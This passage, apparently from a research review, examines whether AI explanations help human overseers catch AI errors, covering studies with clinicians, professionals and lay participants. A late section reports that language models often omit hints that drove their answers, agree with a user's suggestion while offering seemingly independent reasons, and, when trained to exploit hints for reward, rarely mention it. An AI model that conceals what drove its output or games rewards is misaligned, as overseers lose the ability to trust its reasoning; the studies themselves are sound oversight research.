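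Bansal and colleagues also tried using the score to decide what to explain. When the AI's confidence was low, the software highlighted evidence for both answers to encourage people to reconsider. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In the review tasks, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 cases where its confidence was lower, so people who became suspicious of all of them would have rejected many right answers.

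Poor explanations do not seem to be the whole problem either. Replacing the AI's highlights with a human expert's made no significant difference to accuracy. On beer reviews, though, 70% of people who saw the expert's highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

Participants' accounts suggest why the explanations helped them catch so few errors. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Many mentioned the explanations, and some said they had used them to skim the reviews faster, but only 17 people (5%) said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

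People who check the evidence behind an AI's answers may also be more critical of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used this evidence reported relying on the AI less, while people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to check the evidence.

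In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues tested explanations that showed important features, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations led people to rely on the AI more appropriately than advice alone did. Those that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them also followed wrong advice more often.

### Fluent explanations from language models

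The explanations in these experiments were mostly highlighted words, lists of features or similar cases. A language model can write a paragraph that sounds like a colleague's reasoning, which might be easier to check or just more persuasive.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people catch errors. The 320 participants read facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

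The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong predictions separately, so this finding is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words.

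Explanations written to be extremely persuasive seem to have partly backfired. People followed them less often than the neutral ones, perhaps because they noticed the exaggeration, and took much longer to decide. A provider that wants people to accept its system's outputs would do better with a calm, reasonable tone, which an honest provider would also choose.

### Splitting the advice into parts

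Another idea is to show people the separate judgments behind an answer. If an AI uses both a scan and a patient's blood tests, a doctor might want to know when the two support different conclusions.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some people also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

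| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

With the most detailed display, people decided correctly most often but caught the fewest AI errors. Mishra and colleagues calculate that simply agreeing with the AI more often would produce almost exactly the change from the first row to the last. Every group would also have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

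The separate verdicts significantly increased acceptance of right advice, but they also significantly reduced how often people overruled wrong advice. The explanations increased acceptance of right advice and improved accuracy, and the drop in caught errors was small enough to be due to chance. This result is better, but it does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

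People also used the separate verdicts badly. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, people who could see this accepted the overall advice more often. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the advice more.

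In a real system, agreement might well be a sign that the answer is right, so some extra trust would be sensible. But conflict would also be a sign that something is wrong, and the people in this experiment ignored it, even though an overseer needs that warning more than the reassurance.

### Separating a prediction from its explanation

Most experiments show an answer and its explanation together, so it is hard to know which of them changed a person's mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed the two separately. They asked 27 people to find the missing part of a pattern in visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap. They could change their own answer after seeing each one.

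| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. This is a problem for oversight, because an overseer who feels confident in a decision has a reason to stop checking it. The explanations may be more useful than these results suggest, since people saw them after deciding whether to follow the AI and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

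In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave each group of people a different kind of help. The AI was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. People who saw its explanation in words corrected 16.2% of its errors, while people who saw the probability it gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5%. With only 20 people in each group, this difference was not quite statistically significant.

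The third experiment is the best evidence in favour of explanations. It used LSAT logic questions, with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
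| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A general tendency to agree cannot produce both effects. These readers were also the only group to beat the AI's own score. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a careful reader may notice where the argument fails. A verbal description of a visual pattern is much harder to check.

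Each group again had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test result for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The accuracy gain is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear how much of the improvement in error correction would be replicated in a larger study. Even this group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

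The scoring may also understate how many errors people noticed. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as corrected only if the person found the right answer, so someone who rejected the AI's answer to an LSAT question but chose another wrong one got no credit. That is fair for a doctor who has to choose a treatment, but an overseer whose job is to stop a faulty system only needs to know that something is wrong.

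Mixed results like these are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, who may have known too little about the task to recognise a bad reason.

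## What happens when clinicians, officials and other professionals oversee AI?

The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, who might notice a bad reason for an AI system's output that a novice would accept. Researchers have tested whether expertise helps in this way most often in medicine.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes their 2023 experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

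Each clinician diagnosed some patients alone, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Model | Output only | Output with heatmap |
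|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, and this gain may have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful effect is possible. But even with a 7.2-point benefit, clinicians would have done worse with a biased model than with no AI.

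The fault was visible in the heatmaps. For patients over 80, for example, they could highlight low bone density, which is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Many were probably not looking for a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased against or towards particular groups of patients.

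### Choosing antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient. A clinician scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

The researchers scripted the AI so that two thirds of its recommendations were the best choice and one third were poor. Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI. Others came with prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any recommendation.

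| Reasons shown | Score with a good recommendation | Score with a poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Poor recommendations lowered scores overall. Among the individual types of explanation, only facts from the patient's history made clinicians perform significantly worse than they did alone. The difference between 0.262 and 0.298 was not significant, so the experiment does not prove that these facts made poor advice more harmful, but there is also no sign that they helped clinicians reject it.

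The clinicians also did not follow most of the good recommendations. Following one scored 1, so their average of 0.384 across all the good recommendations means they followed at most 38% of them. They would have averaged 0.667 by accepting every recommendation, but they averaged 0.356 with the AI, almost the same as without it. They had some reason to be wary, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which made it impossible to learn how far to trust any of them. The score also measures only agreement with the panel, and psychiatrists disagree about antidepressants.

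### When the advice is always right

An experiment that includes only correct advice can overstate the benefit of explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, each accompanied by a correct diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the evidence. The arrows improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

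Since every suggested diagnosis was correct, doctors were accurate whenever they agreed with it. The experiment therefore shows that arrows make doctors more willing to accept advice. That willingness would help an emergency doctor with a very accurate AI, but the experiment does not show whether the doctor would object to an arrow pointing at healthy lung. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues suspect that many would not, because doctors in their earlier study of the same X-rays often failed to dismiss wrong advice.

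Other medical studies also give little reason to credit the explanations:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last step was not significant.
- *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) reports that 20 physicians made more accurate predictions about lung cancer patients with an AI and SHAP explanations (65%) than without (57%). None of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may deserve all the credit.
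- In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants used an AI that came with either figures on its performance or reasons for its output. They detected 60% to 62% of infections in every group, so the reasons did no better than the figures.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) suggests why explanations may add so little. Intensive care physicians treated simulated sepsis patients while a device tracked their eyes. An AI recommended drug and fluid doses, some of them unsafe. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without turning to the explanations to find out what.

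### Knee scans: an AI that made clinicians better

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, but the experiment is much more encouraging than this figure suggests. Bauer (2026) cites the figure in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on legal liability, as an example of human oversight failing in the way the AI Act anticipates.

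Forty clinicians each read the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. This gave 8,000 pairs of readings.

| The clinician's two answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with AI | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.3% |

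Clinicians made 290 errors with the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), they had been right on their own but then agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Without the AI, they made about 1,024 errors. The share due to automation bias is large partly because the AI prevented so many errors of other kinds.

The clinicians were also good overseers. They gave the right answer in about two thirds of the cases the AI got wrong (6.1 out of 9.1 per 100 cases). In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, their switching rate was 97% and their firmness rate 76%. They were right 96.4% of the time with the AI, compared with 87.2% for clinicians alone and 90.9% for the AI alone. Most experiments do not show this synergy.

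The clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis and its level of confidence, with no explanation of its reasons. The researchers had first shown them examples of its errors and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. Even so, they made more mistakes in low-confidence cases, and none of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

The result may not apply in a clinic, because looking for one injury on 200 scans in a row is easier than ordinary practice. Two of the researchers also worked for a medical AI company.

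### Hiring and lending

An overseer meant to prevent discrimination may have less reason to intervene than a doctor with a sick patient. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

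528 members of the public did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose which person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

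Professionals who used the generic AI received both a global and a local explanation of its bias. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. For example, a man might have two plus signs next to his gender and a woman two minus signs. These professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

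The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, reported earlier that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Both findings can be true, because the two groups could have followed the advice equally often but rarely. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias about nationality. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans tended to prefer German ones, and the professionals acted on their own preferences as much with an AI as without.

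Participants' pay may also have discouraged them from rejecting the biased advice. The generic AI was more than 91% accurate in the researchers' tests, compared with 84.5% for the fair one, so discriminating could be profitable. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Better explanations cannot help much when overseers already understand that a recommendation is discriminatory but have a reason to accept it.

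Even people who object to discrimination may be unable to tell which of an AI's outputs are wrong because of it. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and her team, published in 2024, in which an AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words related to gender rather than the job. But these overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than having no explanation.

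Seeing the gender words made people more suspicious but didn't help them find the errors. People who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, even though a model can use such words as a proxy for gender. The EU's Court of Justice wanted reviewers to understand the reasons for an alert partly so that they could recognise discrimination, but in these experiments seeing the reasons was not enough for that.

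### Screening inventions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social innovation. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's advice to pass or reject an entry, and some also saw its written reasons.

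*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, gives some of the results. Evaluators who saw the model's advice agreed with it about 75% of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. Evaluators who never saw the advice matched it 54% of the time, so seeing it raised agreement by only about 21 percentage points.

The written reasons mattered most when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them were more likely to reject proposals, including many that a panel of four experts wanted to keep. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly overruling a persuasive recommendation. This is a serious problem in early screening, because nobody may look at a rejected proposal again.

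Lane and colleagues report that evaluators did better with advice than without it, whether or not the advice came with reasons, whereas Okoone's article says that adding reasons removed the improvement. In both accounts, advice with reasons led to no better decisions than advice alone. However, the benchmark is only the opinion of four experts, and some of the proposals they wanted to keep may be bad.

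### What an override rate can show

Outside experiments, organisations often know how many outputs their staff overrode but not how many they should have overridden. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020), which lists lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons.

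These reasons suggest poor oversight, but the rate alone does not. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using simple arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions.

final accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an official overrides 100. If she overrides exactly the 100 errors, every decision is correct. If she overrides only right answers, accuracy falls to 80%. If she picks at random, she corrects 10 errors and reverses 90 right answers, so accuracy falls to 82%. Her override rate is 10% in all three scenarios. To improve on the AI, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

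A low override rate limits how much good or harm an overseer can do. An official who overrides 10 of the 1,000 cases cannot raise or lower accuracy by more than one percentage point. She must also have missed at least 90 of the AI's 100 errors. If the AI had made only five errors, the same 10 overrides could have caught them all. An override rate is therefore informative only if the organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong.

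A high rate of rejecting AI advice is no better as evidence of effective oversight. The clinicians who chose antidepressants rejected most of the AI's advice, including most of its good advice, and gained nothing from it.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to separate good overrides from bad ones in real work. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. To help the screener decide, software uses administrative records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the fault made the software show some screeners the wrong score.

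*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the software should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners heard the caller's allegations, which the software did not use in the score, and they could look at the family's records themselves. A screener who hears about a serious injury has a reason to investigate even if the score is 3, so she can catch a mistaken score without any explanation of it.

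This is some of the best evidence for human oversight because the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs with real families. But it shows only that they resisted scores the software had miscalculated. Even a correctly calculated score is a prediction that may be wrong about a particular child.

### Are experts better overseers than lay people?

Knowing the job well seems to help people catch an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

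| Experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on those cases would not discover that some were more than twice as likely as others to resist a wrong suggestion. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

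The clinicians in the knee experiment were much better at resisting wrong advice. Their question had a clearer answer, and the researchers had warned them about the AI's errors instead of building their trust in it. Expertise made a difference there too. The table shows averages per person over 200 scans.

| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Errors the AI corrected | Right answers the AI spoiled |
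|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Trainee specialists | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

Non-specialists gained the most from the AI but were also the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. With its help, they were nearly as accurate as specialists working without it, which would be a good reason for a hospital without specialists to buy it. But that hospital's staff would also be the least likely to catch the AI's errors if it worked badly on their patients.

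Knowing about AI may not help professionals oversee it. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The more familiar clinicians chose slightly worse treatments on average but were more confident in their choices. They also rated the recommendations as more useful, although they rarely followed them.

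Professionals are difficult to compare directly with lay people because researchers usually give the two groups different tasks. Both groups follow wrong advice, and seeing the AI's reasons rarely prevents this. Professionals' main advantage is that they can often reach the answer another way, such as by reading the scan or listening to the caller. They lose much of this advantage when they oversee AI outside their own speciality. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues note that at night and on weekends, doctors without radiology training often have to read X-rays with no radiologist available to report on them.

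## When do explanations help an overseer, and when do they mislead?

Professionals catch an AI's errors mainly by working out the answer another way, which takes time. An explanation could save time by giving them a quick way to check the answer. Most explanations don't do this, which may be why they improve decisions so little on average.

### Checking an answer instead of working it out

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long time, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

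An explanation's format matters less than what a person can check with it. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle the question. But highlighted words in a film review do not show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer can praise the special effects at length and still conclude that the film is terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five tasks where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to achieve it without any explanation. The split depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. They judged that arguments for law school test answers did not, yet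 Cohen and colleagues later found that a language model's arguments helped people with the same kind of question.

Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose a person identifies 80% of photographs correctly and an AI only 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts those answers and identifies the rest herself.

accuracy = 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%

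Checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. If an AI says a maze can be solved and its route crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through, so the overseer has to work out the answer from scratch. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, even a correct route to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

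A patient risk score is hard to verify when it is given, because nobody can yet check whether the patient will deteriorate. A list of the reasons for the score can expose a slipped sensor, but if all the measurements are right, the nurse cannot tell from the list whether a score of, say, 85 is right.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

A person who could check an answer may still decide not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

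Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong suggestions |
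|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with no route shown | More often |
| Drew the route on small or medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Drew the route on large mazes | Less often |
| Gave the route as written directions instead of a drawing | More often |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Less often |

The drawn route also made people more accurate in large mazes. It made little difference in small ones, probably because people could solve them about as quickly as they could check the route. In a small extra test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

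A rough formula shows what a person gains from checking, assuming that she can correct any error she finds.

value of checking = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × gain from correcting it

With a 50-cent payment, checking a maze is worth 0.2 × 1 × 50, or 10 cents. With a 1-cent payment, it is worth 0.2 cents. If the AI were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, checking would be worth only 0.5 cents even with the 50-cent payment. A hospital that buys a more accurate system therefore gives its nurses less reason to check each score, although the remaining errors may be just as dangerous.

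The explanations in the maze experiments were ideal for an overseer because every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake. The explanation for a wrong risk score may contain no such mistake, and a nurse who keeps checking explanations without finding any mistakes has good reason to stop checking.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

An explanation can also influence people who never check it. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations increased trust even when they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Explanations with no such basis cannot help an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones, because software can produce them for both.

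The maze experiments suggest that explanations don't always have this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in how often people accepted wrong suggestions between those who saw written directions, such as "left, up, right", and those who saw no explanation. The directions were tedious to check, so if people trusted anything that came with reasons, those who saw them should have accepted more wrong suggestions. A list of turns may just be less persuasive than the fluent paragraphs that led people to follow GPT-4o's wrong predictions in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

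### Learning from outcomes

People might learn which explanations to distrust if they found out afterwards which answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 of those studies told any participants the right answer after each case. In a typical study, people attended one session, had no practice, and judged about 30 cases without learning how they had done.

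When people had AI explanations, feedback seemed to make a large difference. People and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations with feedback, but worse by 0.31 without it. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations, which fits the idea that feedback teaches people how to use explanations.

This result is promising but tentative. The estimate with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. More importantly, none of the studies experimentally varied whether people received feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain their better results. For example, feedback is easiest to give on tasks with a clear right answer, and explanations may also be easier to check on those tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for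 the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but with so few studies they could not rule out every other difference.

Hospitals would also struggle to provide such clean feedback. Outcomes arrive late, and if staff treat a high-scoring patient who then recovers, nobody knows whether the score was wrong or the treatment worked.

### Explanations that are wrong about the model

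A local explanation can look right and still misdescribe what the model did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heatmap methods for image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful heatmap should have changed a great deal. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same heatmap as before. Their heatmaps largely traced the edges of objects in the image. A doctor who saw a lung neatly outlined in such a heatmap would have no way to know that it revealed almost nothing about how the model reached its diagnosis.

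The written reasoning of language models has a similar problem. Many models now write step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

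In a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. When the hint invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9%.

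Which text the overseer sees also matters. In a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, though final answers may also omit it because they are short. Either way, an overseer who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

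These percentages are rough. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three ways. The rates may also not apply to models released since, because differences between models are large.

Suppose a doctor tells a language model that she suspects pneumonia and asks for a second opinion. The model agrees because she suggested it, but justifies its answer with a convincing paragraph about the X-ray. She now mistakes its answer for an independent opinion that confirms hers.

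Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer matters less than whether a person can verify that answer. This is reasonable for a maze, where a correct route is useful however the AI found it. But an overseer checking for discrimination or reliance on a spurious cue needs to know what drove the output. A plausible reason that did not drive it is then worse than no reason, and even faithful methods can disagree with each other.

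Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that a chain of thought can be informative about dangerous behaviour without fully matching the model's internal computation. In support, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. But Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

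### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Delaying the AI's advice is one way to make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of meals.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they made their own decision before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

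| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests they also made slightly less use of right advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

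The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the most important ingredient on the plate, so a person could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph. Few people did so when the advice appeared immediately.

If a doctor must diagnose every patient before she sees the AI's diagnosis, the AI may catch some of her mistakes but will save her little work. A hospital that bought the AI to save time will be tempted to drop this requirement.

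### Evidence for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision aids should present evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which this approach made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did. However, they also failed slightly more often to use the AI when they should have.

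Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI explanations with people reporting illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Participants had to find two illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the German legal provision that each one broke. One group of 150 saw a highlighted provision with reasons, while another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

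| | One recommendation with reasons | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong is one of the largest in this literature. The loss of 4.7 points when it was right could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, arguments for and against lead to more correct decisions overall than the recommendation does only when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time.

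Some of the gain may come from not highlighting an answer. The arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and platforms need those reasons to judge a complaint. The arguments also did not reduce unnecessarily severe action when the AI suggested too broad a provision. In that case, 91.7% of people who saw the arguments chose to remove the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a recommendation, but the difference was not significant.

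Weighing arguments also takes more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation. A nurse with thirty patients on a night shift, for example, probably does not want to weigh arguments about each one. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale.

### Showing the sources

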